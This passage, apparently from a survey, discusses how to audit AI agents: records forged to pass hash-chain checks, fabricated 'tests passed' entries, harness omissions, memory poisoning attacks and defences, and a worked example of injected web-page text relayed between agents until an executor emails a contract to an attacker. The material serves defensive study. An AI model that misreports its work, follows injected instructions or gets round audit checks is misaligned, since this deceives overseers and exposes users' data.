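They also adopt a limit that Schneier and Kelsey described in 1999. Once an attacker controls the machine, the log can protect earlier entries but can't guarantee that later ones are true. The system explicitly doesn't aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't ensure that every event gets there.

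### No outside check in sixteen frameworks

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for the records agents produce today. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove that conduct. They first audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see whether each one keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

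None of the sixteen frameworks kept an append-only log written by something outside the framework. Thirteen kept no append-only log, and the other three wrote their own. One of those three adds a checksum, which it also computes itself.

Language models read the code for this audit and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts on outside checking and gave partial credit on the last. Two people re-judged a sample of the audit's other verdicts and agreed on 26 of 33, just below the 80% threshold the researchers had set in advance. The verdicts on outside checking therefore depend on the two models. However, the audit reports only an absence, so a single counterexample in the frameworks' public code would refute it. The audit left out Claude Code because its source isn't public, and four of the sixteen projects had seen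 almost no development in the past year.

Next, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider and made the agent write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that all the tests had passed, although the model had never produced that statement. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification, as the formula predicts.

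They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts for a single call, and leaves both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Nothing suggests the omissions were deliberate, and the rejected calls never ran. But an auditor may need to see rejected attempts, as in the case of the reworded email, and the records look complete without them.

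Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader can't identify those 33 without another record to compare them with.

### What a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reader can spot a false record by its inconsistencies. They had five harnesses, driven by Claude Sonnet 5, attempt 14 programming tasks twice each, for 140 runs. Three models then read the records, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written.

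The models were good at explaining what had been wrong with the code, naming the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when given only the final code. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages that supported its answer and label where they came from, and a fixed rule then checked who had written each passage. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 87% of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but under the rule only 69% did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the figures were 96% and 41%. The rule was lenient, since it accepted tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness.

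For the main test, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed an item, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one that never happened. The models saw the original and the copy in separate sessions, and no person saw both. Each reader had to decide whether someone had altered the record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
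|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

If false alarms matter, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught many more but also flagged two out of five unaltered records. If one record in a hundred were altered, about 9% of Claude's alarms and 2% of Gemini's would be correct, so neither would be much use for screening a large archive.

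These results apply to careful alterations. The researchers improved their editing script over five rounds, until another copy of Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered version when shown both side by side. Cruder forgeries would probably be easier to catch.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, a difference too small to mean much. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records than of the incomplete ones. The invented statement about passing tests was easier to detect. Claude flagged it in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11, presumably because the record contained no test output to support it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

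### A second writer

A harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at those two points. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. A recorder in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent ran, logged every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness's control.

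A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or a rewrite. This doesn't require a reader to judge whether the text seems plausible, but the program needs a short set of rules for each record format, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

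In an early test, the program caught 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they added more exemptions to fit those records, it flagged only one, but that lower rate may not hold for other records.

A later revision of the study, which first appeared in September 2026, dealt with this problem. The researchers fixed all the rules in advance and then made 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It found nothing false in the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, and every missing item was a tool call that SWE-agent had dropped.

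They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write fabrications that would get through. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. In 35 others, the model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 passed because the program checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry account for only one item in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness that the original version had accepted.

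A harness could also give the same false information to the model and the record. The researchers tested this by changing the output of failed tests to passes before it reached either one, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. The sandbox recorder had captured how each test process actually ended, which exposed the falsification in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

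All of this assumes that the sandbox's operator is honest, since the operator could rewrite the ledger too. The model's provider keeps its own copy of the model calls, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to the ledger's. They checked only one provider.

The ledger can't verify the prompts that the harness writes. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger shows only whether that process reported success or failure. One of the two missed alterations was to an output of this kind. The ledger takes up at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks, and 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers used.

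The study covers five coding harnesses, 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each and a single operator, so we don't know how well the comparison would work on an agent that runs for days. I would still give it more weight than most results in this area, because the researchers registered their predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held.

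### Receipts from the service that receives a call

A ledger in the sandbox doesn't show what happened at a remote bank, but the bank knows which order it received. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that services sign receipts for the requests they receive. Its protocol, Sello, is meant for an owner who doesn't fully trust either the agent or the company that runs it.

When the payments agent calls the bank, it presents an authorisation token, a signed permit that contains the owner's public encryption key. The signature prevents the agent from substituting a different key. The bank carries out or refuses the order and writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public Merkle log. Independent witnesses also sign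 the log's roots. The owner later looks up the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and proofs, and decrypts them.

The receipt contains only a hash of the order, so it doesn't reveal the amount or the payee. The owner has to take the order from the deployer's trace, hash it, and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the deployer has changed the account number in its trace, the hashes won't match.

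Receipts add too little overhead to be an obstacle. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one, and each receipt was 467 bytes. The tests used a simulated log, so these times leave out network delays. Those delays need not slow the service's answer to the agent, because it can submit receipts afterward.

Receipts only work if the service issues them. If the bank doesn't, the owner finds nothing in the log for the payment, just as if the agent had never contacted the bank. The owner can therefore infer little from a missing receipt until most services issue them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He sees no reason for a service to start on its own, and suggests that regulators could require receipts or that payment systems could make settlement depend on them.

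Even with full participation, a set of valid receipts may be incomplete. A log operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services submit to several independent logs, but the current version of Sello doesn't guarantee a complete answer. A bank that colludes with the deployer could also sign a false receipt.

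### One claim about external emails

Many firms already have second writers, such as a mail gateway that logs every message leaving the company. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through how an auditor could use such records. In their example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues constructed the records for teaching, so the case illustrates a method but provides no measurements.

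The statement is too vague to check. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim auditable when four things are settled before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each must fall within a grant, a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the hash of the attached file. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. This claim is narrower than the original statement because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch.

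The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if they show that the auditor has seen every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing. Three parties write the records:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
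| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved that grant for this recipient and file | Delivery four seconds later, same recipient and file | Complied |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery to an outside address | Violation |
| tx-31 | No grant and no identifier to match it by | Lost in a storage migration | Not specified | Undecidable |
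| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 contradicts the claim for the whole of March. The agent's own interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the policy requires a grant from the server. This verdict depends on the server's log being complete, because otherwise the grant might have existed and gone missing. That is the situation with tx-31, where reporting a violation would confuse a lost record with an approval that never happened. (The loss is still a failure of record-keeping, which the auditor should report separately.)

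The agent's log lists three emails, but the gateway lists four, even though the log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification. Perhaps a person sent the extra one from the agent's account, or the agent used a route that nobody logs, or its software lost the entry. The auditor could tell which happened if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

Even without tx-23, the claim would be unsupported. The auditor would still need a complete gateway log for March, a way to tell which deliveries came from the agent, and a matching grant for each one. The agent's configuration can show that the firm set up an approval step, but not what the agent sent in March.

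### Why integrity doesn't establish completeness

Zhao and colleagues prove that sealing an agent's own log cannot replace the gateway's log. Suppose an agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In one history, it sends nothing else. In another, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Adding signatures, a hash chain or outside checkpoints does not help, because they would cover the same two entries and verify in both histories.

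One proven violation contradicts a claim, but supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation. A gateway provides such records only if all outgoing email must pass through it. Controls on an agent's network access therefore matter for auditing as well as for preventing harm.

The proof is sound if independent writers record accurately and the agent's side never invents actions, though it may omit them. The second assumption is generous, since Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But invented entries would only make the agent's own log weaker evidence, so the argument for a second record still holds.

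### What the draft standards require

Zhao and colleagues compare the method with drafts current in September 2026. The most relevant is the IETF working-group draft for an AI Identity Management System, which describes how agents obtain and use permissions. It states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. It also requires audit records to be tamper-evident. An IETF draft can still change, and its requirements bind only software that claims to follow it, so they create no legal duty.

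The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still not show whether a grant covered a particular email. OWASP asks for those arguments in its December 2025 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant drafts in summer 2026. NIST AI 300-1 provides templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step or a policy check, which belong to the system around the model. NIST AI 200-2, on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies for the quality of interest, which matters when a firm cites a test score as proof that its agent is safe.

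None of these drafts specifies which records would decide a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues want future guidance to have each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. The extra record creates a privacy risk because it may hold the same customers' data in another place. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields the decision rule needs and limiting who can read them and for how long. For the email claim, those fields would be the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash, without the text of the email.

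## Making an agent's memory inspectable

A false entry in an agent's memory misleads the people who read it, as a false log entry would, and also misleads the agent each time a search retrieves it. An operator therefore has to be able to correct the memory as well as read it.

### From writing to use

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) distinguishes four ways for text to reach an agent's long-term memory. Someone can tell the agent to remember a fact. The developer's instructions can contain a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant, and leave the model to decide what qualifies. The harness can have the model summarise a session when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a skill, a written procedure for similar tasks. Unless someone has asked it to save a particular fact, the model decides what to save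 and how to phrase it.

During consolidation, the agent condenses or merges what it has gathered. This saves space but can drop the source of a statement. Dash and colleagues found that the prompts for this step typically don't require the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. A note that a web page gives a new account number for Acme can become "Acme's account number is ...", with the agent as its author. This gives the claim more authority, although nobody has checked it.

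Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads its saved memory into the developer's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. A search usually ranks entries by their similarity to the current request and passes the top few to the model, so even a false entry has no effect if it never ranks high enough.

The model may repeat a retrieved entry as fact, follow it as an instruction, or copy a number from it into a tool call. It may also use old entries to write a new one, which it may later retrieve and use in the same ways.

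### What a person can read and correct

How much an operator can inspect depends partly on the form of storage:

| Form | Reading it | Correcting it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text files | Any text editor will do | Edit or delete the line | Who or what caused the line, unless the agent recorded it |
| Database of single facts | Search by subject, date or writer | Change or delete one row | The surrounding text, if the software split up a longer passage |
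| Vector store | The text is readable if the store keeps it, the numbers used for searching are not | Delete the entry, or rewrite it and have the software recompute its numbers | Which requests will bring the entry up |
| Model-written summaries | Easy, since they are short prose | Edit the summary, or delete it and generate a new one | Which source each sentence came from |

A vector store represents each text as a long list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An operator who reads every entry may still not know which ones the agent will see for a given question, and the practical way to find out is to run the search.

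Summaries are easy to read but awkward to correct, because if the operator fixes only the summary, the next consolidation may bring the error back from the original note. Hermes takes a fixed copy of its memory when a session starts, so an operator who deletes an entry also has to restart any session that has already loaded it.

Memory that is easy to read may still be easy to poison. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks against three kinds of memory. Whole passages stored verbatim were the most vulnerable, because the false statement survived intact. Storing notes combined with summaries weakened the false statement somewhat. Memory stored as single facts was the most resistant, because the software split a hostile passage into pieces and a search might return only one.

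### How a false entry gets in and why it lasts

If several people share an agent's memory, any of them can leave an entry that affects the others. The best-known early demonstration is MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025. It needs only ordinary queries from an ordinary user. They reported storing hostile entries more than 95% of the time and changing the agent's answers more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

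Those rates depended heavily on the memory being empty. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records, trying to make it return the wrong patient's data. With nothing else in memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When they added six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. With GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate entries often pushed the hostile ones out of the search results. With Llama, the hostile entries still appeared in the results almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples instead.

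This test used only one pair of patients and one question, and its six entries are far fewer than a working hospital system would have. The retest is good evidence that the early rates came from favourable conditions, but it doesn't establish a rate for real deployments. The protection also depends on legitimate entries resembling the user's question more closely than hostile ones do, and an experiment described below shows what happens when they don't.

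Outsiders with no access to the agent can reach it through its tools instead. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five agents that handle email against an attacker who could only send the user a message. The agents stored about 98% of the hostile content, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did. In one scenario, the agent sends a message meant for a colleague to the attacker's address. The high storage rate isn't very surprising, because such agents tend to keep every interaction.

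A false entry can also come from another agent that shares its notes. Gao and colleagues compared the three channels and found that entries from tool results and other agents consistently corrupted more answers than entries from the user. A policy that checks only what users type would miss the more dangerous channels.

A false entry has to get into memory only once to affect later sessions. In those sessions the agent sees the entry but not the email or web page it came from, so the context may not show that a stranger wrote it. Deleting the email or blocking the website doesn't remove the entry. Some agents come to rely more on the entry over time. Dash and colleagues point out that an agent that refines its own skills treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed, and may build later steps on a malicious one.

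### How often poisoning works and what filters stop

In June 2026, Dash and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,240 cases and used it to test the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each case hid hostile text in material that the agent handled during a task. The researchers checked whether the text reached the agent's memory, then opened a new session, made a related request, and checked whether the agent behaved as the attacker wanted.

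Averaged over the types of attack, the text reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Of the entries that reached memory, 17% affected the later session on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. About 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes succeeded at both steps, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the results.

Since both agents used the same model, the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves more readily, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, and loads the result into the model's context every session. The gap was widest for plain false statements that looked like ordinary knowledge, which reached memory 8.3% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.5% on Hermes. An operator can therefore reduce the risk a lot by having an agent save and load less, but the agent will also remember less useful information.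 The rates may differ with other models. For email, chat and web pages, the researchers also placed the hostile text directly in the context, marked as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it as it would in practice.

Gao and colleagues followed in July with 1,227 cases and ten language models. They measured how often the planted memory changed the model's answer to the one the attacker wanted. Without a defence this happened in 63% of cases, ranging from 55% for GPT-4o to 67% for GPT-5. The same models answered correctly 94% of the time when nobody had tampered with the memory. The following table gives the share of corrupted answers for some of the defences they tried:

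| Defence | One false entry | Several entries that do harm only together | Entry that stays dormant until a certain task | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Ranking by reliability of source | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Second model judges each entry before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Combination of checks at saving and retrieval | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

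Checks before saving work well against a single entry that is plainly wrong, but less well when each entry looks reasonable alone, or when an entry matters only in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. A filter that checks one entry at a time lacks the information to recognise such cases. Filters are still clearly worth having, since the combination cut corruption by more than four fifths and reduced accuracy on untampered memories by less than one percentage point. However, one answer in nine was still corrupted, which is too many for an agent that moves money.

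The overall 63% isn't an estimate of how often attacks would succeed in real use. Half of the cases are the dormant type, which has the highest rate. The reviewers who selected the cases also removed multi-entry attacks whose entries didn't produce the intended effect together. Each test memory contained only the background for that case and the planted entries, so there was little other content to crowd out the planted entries.

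Filters built to catch prompt injection do worse. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best, PromptArmor, flagged 68% of hostile inputs and 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs in the text but only 43% of those without. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning didn't help.

### A provenance record, field by field

Since filters let some false entries through, the operator needs records that help to find them afterwards. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, present a memory system that stores the following with every entry:

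| Field | Contents | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number | Lets other entries refer to this one |
| Content | The saved text | Shows what the agent could read later |
| Writer | The user, a particular agent, a tool or an outside source | Shows who saved the text, though not who first made the claim |
| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data | Confirms that a stored copy of a web page or email is the one the entry came from |
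| Context hash | A fingerprint of the prompt at the time of writing | Confirms that a stored trace shows what the model had read |
| Trust label | A number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) | Shows how the system rated the entry when it was written |
| Parents | Identifiers of the earlier entries it drew on | Makes it possible to follow a claim back to its source or forward to its copies |
| Weights | A number from 0 to 1 for each parent | Estimates how strongly each parent influenced the text |
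| Time and random value | The moment of writing and 16 random bytes | Gives the order of events and keeps identical texts apart |
| Signature | A digital signature over all the other fields | Reveals changes by anyone without the writer's key |

The context and source hashes are useful only if someone has kept the originals. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave prompts out by default, so a deployer could have a valid context hash and nothing to compare it with. The writer field is also easy to misread, because if the agent summarises a web page, the agent is listed as the writer and the page appears only through the parent entries and the source hash.

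Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers, recommend that each entry also record the user's original intent, the step of the plan that produced the entry, and the permission under which the agent saved it. Ouyang and Hou's record doesn't include these fields. An investigator could use these fields to examine why an agent that was supposed to check the weather saved a supplier's bank details. Chen and colleagues also recommend quarantining any entry that nobody can attribute. They present this as a principle drawn from other people's work and haven't tested it.

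### Keeping a label on everything derived from a source

A signature doesn't help much against a false claim that the agent has summarised, because the agent signs the summary itself and the signature is genuine. Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, therefore works out the label of a new entry from the labels of its parents:

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is a threshold that the deployer sets. Higher labels mean less trust, so an entry is no more trusted than its least trusted parent with a weight above τ. An untrusted label therefore persists along any chain in which every weight exceeds τ, because the rule takes the maximum of a set of labels that includes the previous entry's.

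The guarantee depends on accurate weights, which the deployer can set in one of three ways. The simplest is to give a weight of 1 to everything the model had retrieved when it wrote the entry. This catches every influence that came through retrieval, but a single web page in the context makes the new entry untrusted even if the model ignored the page. A second language model can instead estimate each parent's influence, but this requires an extra call for every write, and the estimates may be wrong. The third method measures the model's attention to each parent during writing, which requires access to the model's internals that most commercial models don't provide.

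Suppose the estimated weight is 0.9 for the first step away from a web page and falls by 30% with each further step. The fourth weight is then about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps the label through four rounds of summarising and removes it at the fifth. For chains of five steps, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of no more than 0.1.

If no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the entry as trusted. This default is permissive from a security standpoint, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative. An attacker who can make the second model underrate every parent's influence could get an entry derived from untrusted content labeled as trusted. A deployer can instead treat entries without clear parents as untrusted, but this causes more false alarms.

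MemLineage was tested against three kinds of memory poisoning in a simulation with scripted attacks and no real language model. Without a defence, all three succeeded. Signatures alone stopped only the kind in which an unregistered party wrote the entry. MemLineage stopped all three, adding less than a millisecond per operation. The result mostly confirms that the software follows its own rule, because the attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

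A second test used a real model and six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. With normal settings and no defence, only one of the six attacks worked, which left little to measure, so the researchers deliberately made the agent vulnerable. All six attacks then worked both with no defence and with signatures alone, but none worked with MemLineage. This is encouraging, but six cases can't show how reliably MemLineage would track influence through months of real notes.

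*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites a machine-checked proof by Louck that no defence based on content or derivation history is sound if an attacker can launder a claim's origin. The attacker can do this through the agent's own summaries or through a trusted tool that repeats the claim. According to Louck, the system has to bind each claim to its origin when the claim is first written, and raise the claim's standing only after corroboration. MemLineage records origins at the time of writing, but its labels still depend on estimated influence, so Louck's result seems to apply wherever the estimate misses a link.

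### From a web page to a proposed payment

In a simple example with invented weights, the payments agent looks up Acme, reads a web page that gives a new bank account for the firm, and saves a note about it. The harness labels the note with a 3, meaning external.

A week later, the agent summarises what it knows about Acme. It draws on the note, which is labelled 3, with a weight of 0.8, and on an entry in which the user confirmed the contract, which is labelled 0, with a weight of 0.5. Both weights exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the summary gets the higher label, 3. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay Acme 900 euros. The agent retrieves the summary and proposes a payment to the new account.

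MemLineage checks the call before it runs. The deployer has specified which sources may supply each argument: the amount may come from the user, and the account number from the user or the firm's own spreadsheet. The amount passes. The account number fails because it comes from a summary with an untrusted ancestor. The deployer can choose in advance how the system responds:

- It can refuse the payment and tell the agent why.
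- It can ask the user to decide.
- It can remove the summary from the context and have the model try again.
- It can replace the account number with the one in the spreadsheet and record both the rejected source and the approved one.

Asking the user helps only if the question mentions the web page. A user who sees just "Pay 900 euros to Acme?" will probably say yes.

To quarantine the entries, the operator follows the parent links forward from the note and stops the agent from retrieving the note or anything derived from it. The operator may not yet know whether the page was false. It makes sense to include weak links, even those below the threshold, because the operator can release the entries if the page turns out to be correct, and the agent will only have gone without them for a while.

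If the page was false, the operator can roll the memory back by deleting the note and the summary, generating a new summary from the user's entry alone, and checking that no active entry still descends from the note. MemLineage records a deletion as a signed marker that names the entry and gives a reason, and it keeps the original entry's place in the log. An auditor can therefore still prove that the entry existed when the agent proposed the payment.

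Removing the planted entries from memory usually corrects the agent's answer. Gao and colleagues reran requests that had produced corrupted answers, this time without the planted entries. The answer became correct in 96% of cases with one false entry, 89% with several, and 92% with a dormant one. However, they already knew which entries to remove, while an operator has to find them first. Rollback also cannot undo a payment that the bank has already made, though a trace that links payments to memory entries would show which payments to dispute.

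Audit and rollback tend to fail together because they need the same links. If the harness had saved the summary without its parents, an auditor could trace the agent's choice of account only as far as the summary. If an operator deleted the note, the account number would remain in the summary, where the agent would find it again. The operator could restore a backup from before the agent visited the page, but this would discard everything useful the agent had learned since. It would also require knowing when the page came in, which is itself provenance. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the memory could be restored to its exact earlier state because the test software had recorded the identifier of every false entry as it was added.

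Researchers had paid little attention to either problem by early 2026. Chen and colleagues compared 12 defences, none of which protected the integrity of memory. None of the ten benchmarks they reviewed measured recovery time or how much of an agent's operation an audit covers. A single analyst classified the papers, and the search ended in March 2026, so the review does not include the benchmarks from June and July.

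### When a correct label makes no difference

Karunanidhi tested a memory product from the author's own company, using an established set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short chats that plainly stated a wrong answer. These 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

The product screens every entry before saving it, but the screening rejected none of the 360 false entries. In a separate test, it caught 83% of prompt injections hidden in tool results and raised false alarms on only 1.5% of harmless texts with suspicious words. One false entry listed 15 playlists for a user who had 20 on a music service. An operator who read that entry would have no reason to doubt it. To find the error, a filter or a person needs another source for the right number.

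The product also ranks entries partly by provenance. The harness had correctly labelled every false entry as coming from an untrusted channel, while the genuine conversations had a trusted label. For the purpose of this comparison, the ranking formula reduces to

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the genuine entries and 0 for the false ones. A false entry therefore comes out ahead if its lead in similarity is greater than w_t × 0.7 / w_s. With the weights that the product shipped with, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this limit was 0.175. The false entries resembled the questions so closely that their lead was 0.32. Accuracy with provenance ranking was 0.317, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 without it (p = 0.80).

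This also explains why a full memory didn't protect the agent here, though it had in the hospital test. The memory held about 250 genuine entries for each question, but without ranking by provenance, a false entry came first every time.

Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which moves the limit to 0.544. The results depended on what else came from untrusted sources:

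| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without provenance ranking | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False entries are the only untrusted ones | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| Most untrusted entries are harmless but never contain the answer | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The correct answers come from an untrusted source, and nobody attacks | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The 0.700 result overstates the method's benefit, as Karunanidhi acknowledges, because hiding the harmless entries also removed distractions. In the last test, the correct entry disappeared from the search results for all 120 questions. An untrusted entry loses 0.245 points, while even a perfect match in meaning earns only 0.45, so almost any trusted entry on the same subject ranks above it. The agent mostly replied that it didn't know, which is better than a wrong answer but makes the memory useless. An attacker could cause this, as could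 a cautious administrator who labels a good source as untrusted.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only two settings, and one in between might hide fewer good entries. Evidence from Gao and colleagues also supports Karunanidhi's conclusion, since ranking by source reliability reduced the harm from single false entries only from 45% to 44%.

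As an alternative, Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built this. In the experiment, three of the 15 entries the agent retrieved per question were false, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. A stricter limit would still let some false entries in, and the model would have to choose between conflicting entries.

The shipped product recorded provenance perfectly but got almost no benefit from it, because a close enough match could always outweigh a bad label in the ranking. Under a rule such as MemLineage's, the agent may retrieve the web page's account number and even mention it, but the number can't reach the payment function, no matter how well it matches the request.

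Such a rule protects only the actions it covers. If the user asks the agent for Acme's account number and then makes the payment by hand, the agent never calls a payment function, so nothing blocks a payment to the false number. If the agent cited the source of the number in its answer, the user would know it came from a web page and could call Acme before paying.

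## Tracing messages between agents

Text can lose its origin when one agent passes it to another, just as when an agent saves a note. The receiving agent can often tell only that another agent sent the message. If it trusts the sender, it may follow the message as an instruction, even if the content came from a web page that neither agent had reason to trust.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes an order

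Suppose an employee asks a planner agent to prepare for a meeting with Acme. The planner can delegate to a reader, which fetches and summarises web pages, and to an executor, which can open the firm's files and send email. The firm separated these roles partly for safety, so that the agent reading outside web pages can't send email. An attacker has set up a web page that looks like Acme's.

| Step | Content | What the receiver knows about its origin |
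|---|---|---|
| Page to reader | Participants send their current contract to a certain address before the meeting | It comes from a web page |
| Reader to planner | Acme needs the current contract in advance, at that address | The reader wrote it |
| Planner to executor | Email the current Acme contract to that address | The planner wrote it |

The executor sends the contract to the attacker. All the messages between the agents were authentic, and the reader's summary was accurate. A filter on the executor's input would have found only a short, ordinary order from the usual sender. Splitting the roles didn't help, because the planner passed the attacker's text from the agent that could read it to the agent that could act on it.

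A more careful reader might have written "the page asks for the contract". Those words show where the request came from, but the planner can drop them when it writes the order, and no code depends on them.

### What a traceable message carries

To make the planner's order traceable, the software would have to attach five things to it:

| Field | Contents in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
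| Authenticated sender | The planner, with a signature over the whole message | Who sent this? |
| User and task | The employee, preparing for the Acme meeting | Whose work does it serve? |
| Place in the delegation chain | Employee to planner to executor | Through whom did the task come? |
| Sources | The contract comes from the firm's files. The address comes from the reader's message and, before that, from a web page, listed with its time and hash | Where did each claim start? |
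| Data or request | A request to send one email, containing an address that is data | May the receiver act on it? |

These fields would let the executor's harness detect that a trusted planner had supplied an address from an untrusted page, and prompt the employee for approval before sending anything.

The harness should fill in the fields, since an attacker who has manipulated a model could also make it name false sources. The sender and the task are easy to record. Sources are harder because, as with MemLineage's weights, the harness can record everything the planner read but not which text determined the address.

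Wang and colleagues suggest recording this uncertainty with a "candidate" link. Their scheme adds one when content may have flowed from a source into a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports the claim. A candidate link would connect the address in the order to the web page. An auditor could follow the link without mistaking it for evidence that Acme had asked for the contract.

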